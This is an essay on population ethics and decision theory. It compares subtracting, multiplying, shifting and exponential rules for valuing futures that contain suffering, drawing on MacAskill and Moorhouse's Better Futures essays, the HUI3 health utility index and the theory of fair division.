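# How suffering counts in the value of the future: subtracting, cancelling and multiplying

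## What it means to put a value on a future that contains suffering

The value of a future is how good or bad it would be on the whole. Philosophers compare the values of futures when they ask whether humanity's survival matters more than the quality of what follows, or whether some futures would be worse than none. Almost any future with people or animals in it will contain some suffering alongside whatever is good, so comparing futures requires a rule for combining the two.

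Suppose a future civilisation has 1,010 units of resources. (A unit can be any size, such as a star system or a century of some economy's output.) Of these, 1,000 produce goods, things that make a future better in themselves, such as flourishing lives. The other 10 produce bads, things that make a future worse in themselves, such as lives of suffering. Assume for now that a unit of bad is as bad as a unit of good is good. How good is this future?

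Suppose a future civilisation contains 1,000 units of good and ten units of bad. The obvious way to value it is to subtract the bads from the goods, which gives 990. Someone might instead hold that the bads cancel the goods, because a civilisation that keeps beings in this much misery has achieved nothing worth having, however well the rest live. The future would then be worth zero or less. Or the suffering might reduce the value of everything else, shrinking the total toward zero. Multiplying the 1,000 by one half gives 500, and multiplying it by 0.03 gives 30. People who hold these three views can agree about every fact of life in the civilisation and still disagree about how to combine the goods and bads.

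### Numbers for whole futures

A value function is a rule that gives each possible future a number, higher for better futures. Decision theorists use the same device for smaller choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes a utility function as one that assigns real numbers to consequences. If the numbers only had to rank three futures, 3, 2 and 1 would work as well as 1,000, 10 and 1. To call one future twice as good as another, we also need to fix the size of the gaps between the numbers.

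Philosophers usually assign these values using gambles. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays on improving the futures in which humanity survives, William MacAskill (2025) gives human extinction with no morally valuable successor the value 0. He gives the value 1 to the best feasible future, meaning one at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of the ways things could go. A future between these two has the value *p* if having it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble that yields the best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise, because the gamble is worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*. For example, a future as good as a 30 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 70 per cent chance of extinction has the value 0.3. A mostly-great future has a value above 0.5, so it is better than a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction.

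The same procedure, slightly changed, can assign values below zero. For a future worse than extinction, we look for a gamble between that future and the best feasible one that is exactly as good as extinction. If *p* is again the probability of the best future, the bad future's value is −*p* / (1 − *p*). The bad future is worth −1 if the gamble gives each future an even chance, and −9 if it must give the best future a 90 per cent chance.

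This construction works only for views that obey four conditions. Of any two prospects, one must be better or they must be equally good (completeness). If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C (transitivity), and some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as B, however good A is or bad C is (continuity). Mixing the same third outcome into two gambles, at the same odds, must not change which is better (independence). All four conditions can be disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists incommensurable goods, unbounded value, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk as the main challenges to expected utility theory, and Moorhouse and MacAskill call completeness a very substantive assumption. They also distinguish what one should hope for from what one may do. A person can think a 60–40 gamble between the best future and extinction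 is better than a pleasant future that is certain, and still think it very wrong to take that gamble on everyone else's behalf.

The zero point, the level that counts as neither good nor bad, has to be defined as carefully as the gambles. MacAskill and finm (2025) summarised the argument for an online forum in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (finm is Moorhouse's user name). A commenter called OscarD objected that "extinction" was too loose a description of zero, because humanity might die out violently and in pain, which would be worse than nothing, or dwindle pleasantly over a million years, which would be better. MacAskill conceded that they should at least have written "near-term extinction", and said that an exact zero would require a very specific outcome.

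The *Supplement* (2025), a technical companion to a series from the research organisation Forethought, measures a future's value by how much better or worse the universe is for what intelligent life from Earth does in it. Extinction scores 0 because Earth's intelligent life then makes no difference, so a score of 0 doesn't mean that the universe is empty. A future could also score far below 0 even if nobody suffered, for example if AI from Earth filled space with worthless structures and so kept out aliens who would have used the room well. Leaving that case aside, a future below zero will mean one that contains enough bad to be worse than no future.

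### A utopia to measure against

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, Forethought, August 2025) describes a future called common-sense utopia, which is a useful point of comparison. In it, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it as they choose, and all are wonderfully happy. They may do almost anything that does not harm others, and they can choose among many groups and cultures. Science advances without endangering the world, bargaining has replaced war, and nature on Earth has recovered. People are free from "unnecessary suffering", and there is "minimal suffering" among animals and non-biological beings.

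MacAskill and finm compare a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a 10 per cent chance of a truly best-case future and extinction in a few hundred years otherwise. They report a strong intuition in favour of the guarantee, which implies that the utopia is worth well over 0.1 of the best case. They argue that this intuition is mistaken, partly because the utopia's hundred billion people would use a tiny fraction of the resources available to a civilisation spread over many galaxies. In a table from Forethought, common-sense utopia scores 0.8 on two views that put a ceiling on how good a future can be, and 0.0001 on a view with no such ceiling. These figures are made up, but the gap between them fairly reflects how much moral views can differ about a future that nearly everyone would welcome.

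The table also includes the worst feasible future, which scores −1 on two of the views and −10,000 on the third, so the scale itself extends far below zero. By the formula for gambles, a score of −10,000 means that a chance of about 1 in 10,000 of the worst future is enough to offset a near-certainty of the best.

Common-sense utopia also contains some suffering. The amount is "minimal", but a small amount per head could still add up to a large total among a hundred billion people and an unknown number of other beings. If suffering is simply subtracted, a trace of it lowers the future's value only slightly, but if small amounts of bad can cancel large amounts of good, it could remove nearly all of that value.

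### Adding and multiplying

A dimension, or factor, is one respect in which a future can go well or badly: its scale, say, or how happy, free or varied its inhabitants' lives are. A value function that works with dimensions must turn several scores into one number, and the two simplest ways to do this are to add them and to multiply them:

V = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

V = x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ

Under addition, each dimension contributes to the total independently of the others. Raising happiness by 0.1 raises the total by 0.1, whether in a free society or a prison. Under multiplication, the same improvement raises the total by 0.1 times the score for freedom, so it adds much more in the free society than in the prison. Addition also lets a high score make up for a low one. A future with 0.9 for happiness and 0.1 for freedom has the same sum as a future with 0.5 for each, but the products are 0.09 and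 0.25.

When we multiply scores, the ranking of futures can depend on where we set the zero of each dimension. With addition, if we move the zero of one dimension so that every future gains 0.3 on it, every sum rises by 0.3 and the ranking stays the same. But suppose we multiply, and one future scores 0.2 and 0.9 on two dimensions while another scores 0.4 and 0.5. The products are 0.18 and 0.20, so the second future is better. If we add 0.3 to both futures' scores on the first dimension, the products become 0.45 and 0.35, and the first future is better. For multiplication to make sense, we must first decide whether zero happiness or zero freedom means the worst possible amount or the neutral one.

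The same moral theory can often be written as either a sum or a product, so the two methods don't divide theories into two separate groups. Total utilitarianism, for example, values a population by adding up everyone's wellbeing, but that sum equals the number of people times their average wellbeing. This is why Moorhouse and MacAskill can cite it as an example of multiplicative value. On this view, even a cosmically large future has a value close to zero if it is full of the wrong kind of being. The running example can also be written both ways. Its value of 990 is 1,000 minus 10, and it is also 1,010 units times an average of about 0.98 per unit.

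### The product model

Moorhouse and MacAskill use multiplication to explain how a single flaw can undo most of the appeal of an otherwise splendid future. A world of happy and free clones seems to fall far short of the ideal, and so does a world of very diverse, very happy drones engineered to be that way. High scores in other respects do little to make up for the flaw in either world. They list many things a rich and peaceful society could get wrong without noticing, including population size, the treatment of digital minds (possible conscious beings that run on computers), the nature of wellbeing, the division of resources in space, and the trade-off between happiness and suffering. If value is a product, doing badly on any one of these is enough to lose most of it.

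Their toy model scores the future on *N* dimensions and multiplies the scores to get its value. Each score is drawn independently from between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, so its expected value is one half. Because the draws are independent, the expected value of the future is the product of these expected scores, or 2⁻ᴺ. That is 0.5 with one dimension, 0.25 with two, about 0.03 with five, and less than 0.001 with ten. The expected average of the scores stays at 0.5 however many dimensions there are.

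The essay illustrates multiplication with six scores: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, which sounds like a rather good future, but their product is 0.021. Without the 0.03, the other five multiply to about 0.71, so one bad score removes 97 per cent of the value. Adding 0.03 to that score doubles the total, while raising 0.94 to 0.97 adds about 3 per cent.

With five dimensions, a future better than three quarters of the others is worth only 0.034. The best feasible future is worth about 0.48. In the toy model this is the 99.9th percentile, a slightly looser standard than in the paper's definition. Only about 1.5 per cent of random draws exceed half of that value, 0.24, so mostly-great futures are rare in this model even though nothing in it pushes any dimension toward failure.

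These figures depend heavily on choices that nobody has the evidence to make. One is the number of dimensions. In the discussion under MacAskill and finm, the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that if a great many factors multiply together, any effort to improve the future will still leave many others wrong. MacAskill replied that this holds for 100 factors but perhaps not for 5. With 100 factors, the expected product would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is less than a billionth of a billionth of a billionth. Another choice is to treat the dimensions as independent, though a society wise enough to get freedom right may well be more likely to get diversity right. Moorhouse noted in the same discussion that the expected value rises if the factors become more correlated, even when no single factor improves. If all five dimensions share one random score, the expected product is 1/6, more than five times as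 high as when they are independent.

The model is also not a forecast, because its random draws represent a world in which people make no serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcomes. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) warns against inferring that the future's expected value is barely above zero, and gives the example of aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but such machines are common because designers set out to build them.

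Moorhouse and MacAskill use two analogies to argue for multiplying. Individual wealth roughly follows the lopsided distribution we would expect if many factors multiplied together, and a person's wellbeing may depend in a similar way on health, relationships and material comfort. The wealth analogy is weak evidence about moral value because it concerns how people come to have money, not what makes a world good. The wellbeing analogy is more relevant, and it is also the one that involves suffering.

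### Missing goods and present bads

Every factor in the product model lies between 0 and 1, so their product does too. A flaw can therefore remove nearly all of a future's value but cannot make that value negative. If the civilisation with 1,010 units used all of them to produce misery, its score would fall to almost zero, which under this model is still very slightly better than extinction.

A product of factors from 0 to 1 cannot represent a future with negative value, though Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that such futures are possible, and their own table has a worst feasible future far below zero. MacAskill writes that the *Better Futures* series is generally about making good futures better rather than avoiding net-negative ones, and Forethought's supplement assumes that the future has positive expected value if humanity survives. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*,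 Moorhouse told a reader that they left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because such futures are very unlikely or safe to ignore. This is a reasonable simplification for an argument about how hard it is to reach the top of the scale, but a general account of the value of the future must also include negative values.

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask us to imagine someone whose life goes well except for chronic pain, or severe depression, or anxiety. This person is one problem away from the best feasible life today, yet their wellbeing may be much closer to that of the median life than to that of people who do well on every factor. The example is convincing as a description of what pain does to the rest of a life. Pain makes it harder to work, sleep and enjoy company. It reduces what these other goods are worth to the person who has them, just as a low factor in a product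 reduces what the other factors contribute.

But pain is also bad in itself, whereas having no close friends is only the absence of a good. If we remove everything else from both lives, including work, pleasure and knowledge, the friendless life is a blank, rather like dreamless sleep, and a score of zero fits it. The other life still contains pain, and most people would choose dreamless sleep over that, so no score between 0 and 1 can record how bad it is.

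Whole futures differ in the same way. Suppose the civilisation in the running example leaves its last 10 units idle instead of producing suffering with them. Subtraction gives 1,000 for the idle version and 990 for the original. If we multiply instead, and one of the factors is the share of resources that produce good, that factor is 1,000 out of 1,010, or about 0.99, in both versions, because it treats idle resources the same as resources that produce suffering.

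Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves stop multiplying when they discuss actual suffering. They write that tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, and that this may be enough to outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing, so that the world may be no better overall than it was centuries ago. This treats the animals' suffering as a negative amount that is added to the human gains. If "treatment of animals" were instead one factor in a product, a low score for it could shrink those gains but never outweigh them.

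So at least some dimensions must be able to take negative values. If the ten units of suffering have negative value, we need a rule for combining them with the thousand units of good.

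## Why multiplying fails when a factor can be negative, and how to repair it

Multiplying factors fails in three ways when some of them can be negative. Allowing negative factors is the obvious way to include suffering while keeping the formula. Happiness might then run from −1 to 1 rather than from 0 to 1, with −0.5 meaning that lives are on average quite miserable.

A future whose inhabitants are miserable and enslaved in beautiful surroundings might score −0.5 for happiness, −0.4 for freedom and 0.9 for beauty. The product is (−0.5) × (−0.4) × 0.9 = 0.18, because the two minus signs cancel. A future that scores 0.5 on all three dimensions gets only 0.125, so the slave society ranks above it. Many combinations of signs cancel in this way. With five factors that can each be positive or negative, 16 of the 32 possible sign patterns give a positive product, and 15 of those 16 include negative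 factors.

When just one factor is negative, the total has the right sign, but improving any other factor lowers it. Suppose happiness is −0.5, beauty is 0.2 and every other factor is 1. The future is then worth −0.1. If replanting forests raises beauty to 0.9, the value falls to −0.45. Beauty may be worth little to people in misery, but it is hard to believe that adding more makes their world four and a half times as bad.

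We could instead multiply the factors without their minus signs, then put one minus sign in front if any factor was negative. This improves the slave society's score to −0.18, but adding beauty to a miserable world still lowers its score. And once one factor is negative, changing the sign of another makes no difference. If happiness is −0.5, a future scores −0.2 whether freedom is 0.4 or −0.4. Cutting freedom from 0.4 to 0 would even raise the score to 0.

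The remaining failure concerns the zero point. Since negative factors cause the trouble, it is tempting to add a constant to every score until none is negative. But a ranking by products depends on where the zeros are, so the constant can reverse it. A future that scores (1, 10) on two dimensions has a product of 10, and one that scores (3, 4) has a product of 12. Add 5 to every entry and the products become 6 × 15 = 90 and 8 × 9 = 72, so the first future is now better. A line of algebra shows why:

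(x + c)(y + c) = xy + c(x + y) + c²

The last term is the same for every future, so the ranking depends on the old product plus *c* times the old sum. The larger the constant, the more the sum matters. In this example, the order flips once *c* exceeds 0.5. Adding a very large constant to be safe in practice means ranking futures by addition again.

Sums have a weakness that products don't, because a ranking by sums can depend on the units we choose. If we change the units of one dimension so that its scores double, every product doubles and the ranking by products stays the same, but the ranking by sums may change. So to add scores for freedom and happiness, we must know how much freedom is worth a given amount of happiness.

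### Factors with a sign and factors that only scale

Total utilitarianism multiplies the number of lives by their average welfare. Average welfare can be negative but the number of lives cannot, so the product is never positive because two negatives cancelled. The number of lives scales the total without changing its sign. Ten lives with an average welfare of −2 are worth −20, and a hundred such lives are worth −200.

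Here, too, raising one factor makes a negative future worse, but in this case it should, because the number of lives in a miserable world measures how much misery there is rather than adding a separate good. Duration and intensity work in the same way, but beauty, freedom and variety are good in their own right. So we can safely multiply by a factor if it measures the amount of whatever is positive or negative, but we should be wary of multiplying by a separate good.

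This shows where to put the negative numbers but not how to arrive at them. We still have to judge whether a life with much pleasure and some agony has positive or negative welfare, and every difficulty in that judgment also affects the average welfare of many such lives.

The formula also has the problem with the zero point. Ten lives at a welfare of 5 are worth 50, and a hundred lives at 0.4 are worth 40. If we decide that we set the neutral level one unit too high, every life gains one unit, the totals become 60 and 140, and the larger population now has a much higher total. A total utilitarian faces a substantive question about which lives are neither good nor bad for the people who live them, and no choice of scale can settle it.

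People who want to keep several dimensions that are good in their own right, and still multiply them, need another way to handle the signs.

### Measuring from the worst state

The economists Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura avoided negative factors in 1979 by measuring everything from the bottom. Their subject was how a society should rank its options when its members disagree. They picked a reference state *x₀* that is among the worst imaginable for everybody, and multiplied each person's distance above it:

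W = (u₁(x) − u₁(x₀)) × (u₂(x) − u₂(x₀)) × … × (uₙ(x) − uₙ(x₀))

Here *uᵢ(x)* is the welfare, or utility, of person *i* in state *x*. Economists call this a Nash welfare function, after John Nash, who used a product of gains to solve bargaining problems. No distance can be negative, so two bad outcomes cannot cancel each other, and an improvement for one person never lowers the total.

We can do the same with the dimensions of a future. Suppose happiness and beauty both run from −1 to 1, and we add 1 to each. The worst future then scores 0 × 0 = 0 and the best scores 2 × 2 = 4. If extinction is neutral on both dimensions, it scores 1 × 1 = 1, so a future is worse than extinction if it scores below 1.

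A future with −0.5 for happiness and 0.8 for beauty scores 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9, slightly worse than extinction, which scores 1. Suppose we then learn that happiness and beauty could each fall to −10 instead of −1. We must now add 10 to each instead of 1, so the same future scores 9.5 × 10.8 = 102.6, while extinction scores 100. The future now ranks slightly above extinction, although we have only changed our minds about how bad other futures could be. This happens because a lower minimum requires a larger constant, which, as the algebra above shows, gives more weight to the sum of the two values, and −0.5 + 0.8 is positive.

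The method also gives a product of zero to every world where happiness is at its worst possible level, whatever the other scores are. A world of the deepest misery with perfect freedom therefore ties with an equally miserable world with no freedom. The method also requires a worst possible level to measure from, and there is none if suffering could always be worse, as some philosophers hold.

### Multiplying first and shifting afterwards

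Health economists meet the same problem on a smaller scale, because many people judge some states of health to be worse than death. The Health Utilities Index Mark 3, or HUI3, is a measure of health that researchers at McMaster University in Canada developed for clinical studies and population surveys. It describes a person's health by eight attributes: vision, hearing, speech, walking, dexterity, emotion, cognition and pain. Each attribute has five or six levels, which makes 972,000 possible combinations. Statistics Canada's *Mapping the Washington Group on Disability Statistics Disability Measure to the Health* (2025) gives the scoring formula, in which *b₁* to *b₈* are the factors for the eight attributes:

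u = 1.371 × (b₁ × b₂ × … × b₈) − 0.371

Perfect health, with every factor at 1, scores 1, and death scores 0. The factors are always positive, and the smallest is 0.42, for a person who cannot remember anything or think at all. Two bad attributes therefore can't cancel, and raising any factor raises the total. Negative scores come only from subtracting 0.371 at the end, so a health state counts as worse than death when the product of the eight factors is below about 0.27.

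No single attribute can bring the product that low. The worst level for emotion is described as "so unhappy that life is not worthwhile", and its factor is 0.46. A person at that level who is healthy in all other respects scores 0.26, which is well above death and seems inconsistent with the description. Severe pain that prevents most activities has a factor of 0.55, and combining the two brings the score just below zero.

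| State of health | Canadian formula | Japanese formula |
|---|---|---|
| Worst level of emotion, otherwise healthy | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Worst level of pain, otherwise healthy | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Worst levels of emotion and pain | −0.02 | 0.18 |
| Worst level of all eight attributes | −0.36 | −0.002 |

The Canadian numbers come from interviews in Hamilton, Ontario, which HUI3's developers describe in *What were they thinking when providing preference measurements for generic health states* (Feeny, Furlong and Torrance, 2018). Respondents first placed health states on a visual scale. Then they compared living in some state for the rest of their lives with a gamble between perfect health and either death or the state with all eight attributes at their worst. The corresponding gamble in MacAskill's procedure for whole futures is between the best feasible future and extinction.

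Feeny and colleagues questioned 504 people afterwards and found that half had concentrated on two of the eight attributes and another 21 per cent on three. Pain was the attribute people named most often. Few people therefore seem to have weighed all eight at once, yet the formula, which combines all eight, predicts such judgments fairly well. *Multiattribute and single-attribute utility functions for the health utilities index mark 3* (2002) compared the formula's scores for 73 health states with scores from a separate survey, and reports an intraclass correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

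The size of the shift can differ between countries. In *Development of a multiplicative, multi-attribute utility function and eight single-attribute utility functions* (2020), Noto, Shiroiwa and colleagues repeated the exercise in five Japanese cities and arrived at 1.003 times the product, minus 0.003. On this formula, almost nothing counts as worse than death. Of the 774 people whose answers went into it, 548 ranked being dead below the state with all eight attributes at their worst. Noto and colleagues suspect that attitudes to states worse than death explain most of the difference between Japan and Canada, but they leave the question open. They also mention a French version that is very close to the Canadian one. Multiplication fits the answers reasonably well in both Canada and Japan, but only respondents' views about death determine how far below zero the scale should reach.

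Researchers first build a scale that runs from 0 for the all-worst state to 1 for perfect health, which is the Kaneko and Nakamura approach, and then relabel it so that death is 0. On the Canadian scale, death lies about a quarter of the way up from the bottom. This shift doesn't change the order of any two states of health, but it matters once we multiply the score by something else. Health economists multiply it by years of life to get quality-adjusted life years, so ten years at 0.26 add 2.6 such years, and ten years at −0.02 take away 0.2. Only the health score can be negative, so this product never turns two negatives into a positive. A value function for futures could do the same by multiplying the size of a civilisation by a shifted product of its qualities.

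Negative scores still cause problems in some later calculations. *A three-stage approach to measuring health inequalities and inequities* measured health inequality with the Gini index, a standard statistic that cannot handle negative values. The study therefore excluded people with negative HUI3 scores, who have the worst health.

A more serious problem is that multiplying itself makes relief from severe pain count for far less when a person's health is otherwise poor. Curing severe pain raises the HUI3 score by 0.62 for somebody who is otherwise healthy. For somebody at the worst level of the seven other attributes, it raises the score by only 0.01, which is below the 0.03 that Statistics Canada gives as the smallest clinically important difference. Sharp eyesight may be worth less to a person who can do little with it, but it is much harder to accept that pain relief is worth sixty times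 less to a person whose health is otherwise at its worst.

Shifting also treats missing goods as if they were suffering. A future might have no suffering and score 0.5 on each of two factors, diversity and beauty. With the Canadian constants, its value is 1.371 × 0.25 − 0.371, or about −0.03, which is worse than extinction. The effect grows with the number of factors. If we apply these constants to the toy model with five independent factors between 0 and 1, about 99 per cent of random futures come out worse than extinction, and the only thing wrong with most of them is a shortage of good things. The constants describe Canadians' views of illness, so the 99 per cent is not an estimate of how many futures would actually be worse than extinction. But any sizeable shift would have a similar effect, because the product of many fractions is usually small.

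### Using exponentials

The economists Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak gave their names to a formula that has no need of a zero. People who study inequality use it to summarise a list of incomes by one number. Applied to the *n* dimensions of a future, it is

V = −(1/κ) × ln[(e^(−κx₁) + e^(−κx₂) + … + e^(−κxₙ)) / n]

where *κ* (kappa) is a positive number that sets how much the low scores matter. The exponential of a very negative score is enormous, so one terrible dimension can dominate the average inside the brackets. The logarithm then turns the result back into the original units. If all the scores are equal, *V* is equal to them as well.

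Adding 5 to every score multiplies each exponential by the same number, e^(−5κ), which raises *V* by 5 for every future and so can't change any ranking. With *κ* at 0.5, the future that scored (1, 10) goes from 2.4 to 7.4, and the one that scored (3, 4) goes from 3.4 to 8.4. The formula also correctly ranks the slave society below the future with 0.5 on every dimension. With *κ* at 1, their values are −0.17 and 0.5. To find out whether a future is worse than extinction, we score extinction on each dimension, put those scores through the same formula and compare the results.

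The drawback is that we must choose *κ*, and the ranking of futures can depend on it. *V* approaches the plain average of the scores as *κ* approaches zero, and the lowest score as *κ* grows. At *κ* = 0.5 the future with scores (3, 4) is better than the one with (1, 10), but at *κ* = 0.1 the order is reversed.

The running example is even more sensitive to *κ*. Suppose its goods are one dimension, scored at 1,000, and its bads are another, scored at −10. The plain average is 495. The future is worth about 373 when *κ* is 0.001, becomes worse than extinction once *κ* passes about 0.07, and is worth −9.3 when *κ* is 1. Increasing the goods hardly helps at that point, because *V* can never exceed the lowest score by more than ln(*n*)/*κ*. That limit is 0.69 for two dimensions and a *κ* of 1, so even a trillion units of good would leave the value at −9.3.

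The answer is very different if each of the 1,010 units of resources gets its own place on the list, with 1,000 entries at +1 and ten at −1. With *κ* at 1, the result is 0.94 per unit, just below the plain average of 0.98. The ten units of suffering lower the result drastically when they make up half of a short list, but only slightly when they are ten entries among 1,010. Nothing in the formula determines which list to use.

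Exponentials also bring back the need for common units, which multiplication had avoided. Before we can put freedom and happiness on the same list, we must decide how much freedom matters as much as one unit of happiness. The meaning of *κ* also depends on the units: if we measure the same resources in units a tenth of the size, we must divide *κ* by ten to get the same ranking. Exponentials therefore suit someone who is confident about the exchange rates between dimensions but unsure about their zeros, while someone in the opposite position should prefer a product.

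### Treating suffering as a discount

We can also keep the goods and the bads apart and let the bads reduce what the goods are worth. With *g* for the amount of good and *b* for the amount of bad, a simple version is

V = g/(1 + g) × 1/(1 + b)

The first factor rises towards 1 as the goods grow. The second is 1 when there is no suffering and shrinks towards 0 as suffering increases. Neither factor can be negative, and adding goods always raises the score, while adding suffering never raises it. The running example scores 1,000/1,001 × 1/11, or 0.09. Without its ten units of suffering it would score 0.999, so the suffering removes 91 per cent of the value while taking up 1 per cent of the resources.

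Most of that loss comes from the first few units. The first unit of suffering cuts the value from 0.999 to about 0.5, while the tenth cuts it by only 0.009. Someone who thinks any serious misery taints a whole civilisation may welcome the steep initial drop, but the same curve gives almost no value to relieving suffering where there is most of it, much as HUI3 does with pain. The drop also depends on an arbitrary constant. If we replace 1/(1 + *b*) by 1/(1 + *b*/1,000), the running example scores 0.99 instead of 0.09.

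A future with 1 unit of flourishing and 10 units of suffering scores 1/2 × 1/11, or about 0.05, so it still counts as better than extinction. Adding more suffering would not change this, because the score would move closer to zero but never reach it.

If a future contains no good, its score is zero however much suffering it contains, so a universe of only suffering ties with an empty one. In a future with no good and 1,000 units of bad, removing 999 units of bad would leave the score at zero, while adding one unit of good would raise it. Subtracting a constant at the end, as HUI3 does, can't repair this, because it would lower the scores of the suffering universe and the empty one equally, leaving them tied.

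A discount captures how chronic pain spoils friendship and work, but not the badness of the pain itself. Subtracting total bads from total goods would count that badness too, even with a limit on each total.

### Dividing a mixture of goods and bads

Products and negative numbers also meet in the theory of fair division, where the product works well in one region and badly in another. Suppose several people must share out a whole bundle of things they want and things they don't, such as an estate with a house and some debts. *Competitive division of a mixed manna* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2017) studies how they can divide this bundle, the "manna", through a kind of market. Everyone has the same budget. Prices are positive for goods and negative for bads, so taking on a debt leaves a person more to spend on the house. Each person picks the share they like best among those they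 can afford, and prices are set so that these choices exactly use up everything. The resulting competitive division is efficient, meaning that nobody could do better unless somebody else did worse, and nobody prefers another person's share to their own.

An older theorem by David Gale and Edmund Eisenberg covers bundles that contain only goods. If utilities are concave and double whenever a person's share doubles, the competitive division is the one that maximises the product of everyone's utilities. Zero utility has a clear meaning here, since it is what each person has before there is anything to divide.

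Bogomolnaia and colleagues extended the theorem to mixtures. If some division puts everyone above zero, the competitive division maximises the product of utilities among such divisions, and it gives one unique set of utilities. (A person who likes nothing in the bundle ends at zero and is left out of the product.) If no division can bring everyone up to zero, everyone ends below zero. The competitive divisions are then the critical points, which can be local maxima or local minima, of the product of disutilities (the sizes of people's losses) among the efficient divisions that leave everyone with a loss. In the borderline case, where giving everyone exactly zero is efficient, everyone gets exactly zero.

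*Dividing goods and bads under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with two small examples. In each, two people, here called Ann and Bob, share one good and one bad, both of which can be split. In the first, the good is worth 4 to Ann and 1 to Bob, and the bad is worth −2 to Ann and −5 to Bob. Ann minds the bad much less, so she takes all of it. If she also gets a share *x* of the good, her utility is 4*x* − 2 and Bob's is 1 − *x*. The product of their utilities is largest when *x* is 3/4, which gives Ann a utility of 1 and Bob a utility of 1/4.

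In the second example the bad is worth −5 to Ann as well, so there is no longer enough good to keep both people above zero. Under the competitive rule, Ann takes all of the good and nine tenths of the bad, Bob takes the remaining tenth of the bad, and each ends at −1/2. The paper compares this with a rule that equalises people's gains relative to the most each could gain, which would put Ann at 2/5 and Bob at −7/5. The competitive rule never leaves one person better off and another worse off than with nothing to divide.

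Neither minimizing nor maximizing the product of people's losses is a good rule for dividing chores. If one person escapes every chore, the product is zero, its minimum, however heavily the others are burdened. Maximizing the product over all divisions would favor giving each chore to whoever hates it most. The theorem therefore covers only efficient divisions and uses critical points of the product instead of a single best division.

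There can be many of these points. In one case from the 2017 paper, two people share three chores, and four pairs of losses are competitive: 1 and 2, 1.5 and 1.5, 2 and 1, and 2.5 and 0.83. Bogomolnaia and colleagues suggest choosing the pair with the largest product, which is 1.5 and 1.5. With more people and more chores, the largest possible number of solutions grows at least exponentially. A small change in what people dislike can also force a jump to a quite different solution. The companion paper, *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2017), concludes that for bundles made up only of bads, it is more practical to equalise people's losses, each measured as a share of the loss from doing everything.

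The 2017 paper on mixed manna explains why we can't avoid these problems by relabelling chores as goods. Giving someone a chore is the same as withholding an exemption from it, and exemptions are goods. But if five people share one chore, there are four exemptions to hand out, and nobody can use more than one. Ordinary goods have no such limit on how much of the total one person can take, and with this limit the neat results no longer hold.

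The theorem is about fair division, so it is only an analogy for valuing futures. Its factors are the utilities of different people, who would each choose differently, whereas the dimensions of a future are considerations that one evaluator has to weigh. It also selects one division from those available, but a value function has to score every future, including those nobody would select. The analogy does support multiplying when every factor is above a meaningful zero. It doesn't help with the running example, in which 1,000 units of good exist alongside 10 units of bad, because a competitive division never has some people above zero and others below it. Nearly every future we might want to value contains both goods and bads.

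## Subtracting suffering from happiness on a single scale

The simplest rule that lets a future fall below zero adds up the goods, adds up the bads and subtracts:

V = g − w × b

Here *g* is the amount of good, *b* is the amount of bad, and *w* is the exchange rate, the amount of good that exactly makes up for one unit of bad. Under this rule, more good always raises the value and more bad always lowers it, so two bads can never cancel each other. The hundredth unit of suffering counts as much as the first.

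With the exchange rate *w* at 1, the running example is worth 990. The same civilisation would be worth 1,010 if it used all its resources for good, so it achieves 98 per cent of its potential value. This percentage falls quickly as *w* rises.

| Exchange rate *w* | Value of the running example | Share of the achievable value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 98% |
| 10 | 900 | 89% |
| 49.5 | 505 | 50% |
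| 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 1,000 | −9,000 | −891% |

If a fraction *s* of the resources produces bads and the rest produces goods, the future has 1 − (1 + *w*)*s* of its achievable value. The 1 in the brackets stands for the good that those resources could have produced, and *w* stands for the harm they do instead. The missing good and the suffering contribute equally to the loss when *w* is 1, but almost all of the loss comes from the suffering when *w* is 100.

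The units here are units of resources, so *w* combines two things. A rate of 10 could mean that resources can produce suffering ten times as intense as any happiness they can produce, which is largely a factual matter. Or it could mean that suffering counts ten times as much as equally intense happiness, which is a moral judgment. Psychologists have tried to measure the rates people use. Some philosophers hold that no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering, a view that no finite *w* can express.

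### Where the netting happens

If we apply the same *w* to every unit of suffering, the total is the same however we group the units. Many people, in effect, subtract the bads from the goods within each life first, and apply the high exchange rate only to lives that come out negative. They see nothing tragic in an hour of dental pain within a long and happy life, but they would give great weight to a life that contained nothing but pain.

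The result can then depend entirely on the level at which we net suffering against happiness. In one version of the running example, 1,010 people each spend about 99 per cent of their lives flourishing and 1 per cent suffering. In another, 1,000 people flourish all the time and ten suffer all the time. In both, *w* is 100.

| Level of netting | Every life contains a little suffering | Ten lives contain all of it |
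|---|---|---|
| Each moment | 0 | 0 |
| Each life | 990 | 0 |
| The whole society | 990 | 990 |

If good and bad were netted across the whole universe, a distant civilisation's surplus of 5,000 units would keep the higher rate from applying at all to a society with 10 units of good and 1,000 of bad.

Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, suggested that happiness can compensate for suffering only within the same life. He called suffering compensated if it occurs in a life worth living, and uncompensated otherwise. On this proposal, uncompensated suffering is always bad, and other people's happiness does not make it less bad. Compensated suffering is bad when it happens to someone who would have existed anyway, such as a person who suffers intensely at the end of a good life. But if an extra person exists and has a life well worth living, the suffering in that life does not make the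 outcome worse, although the outcome would have been better if the life had contained less of it.

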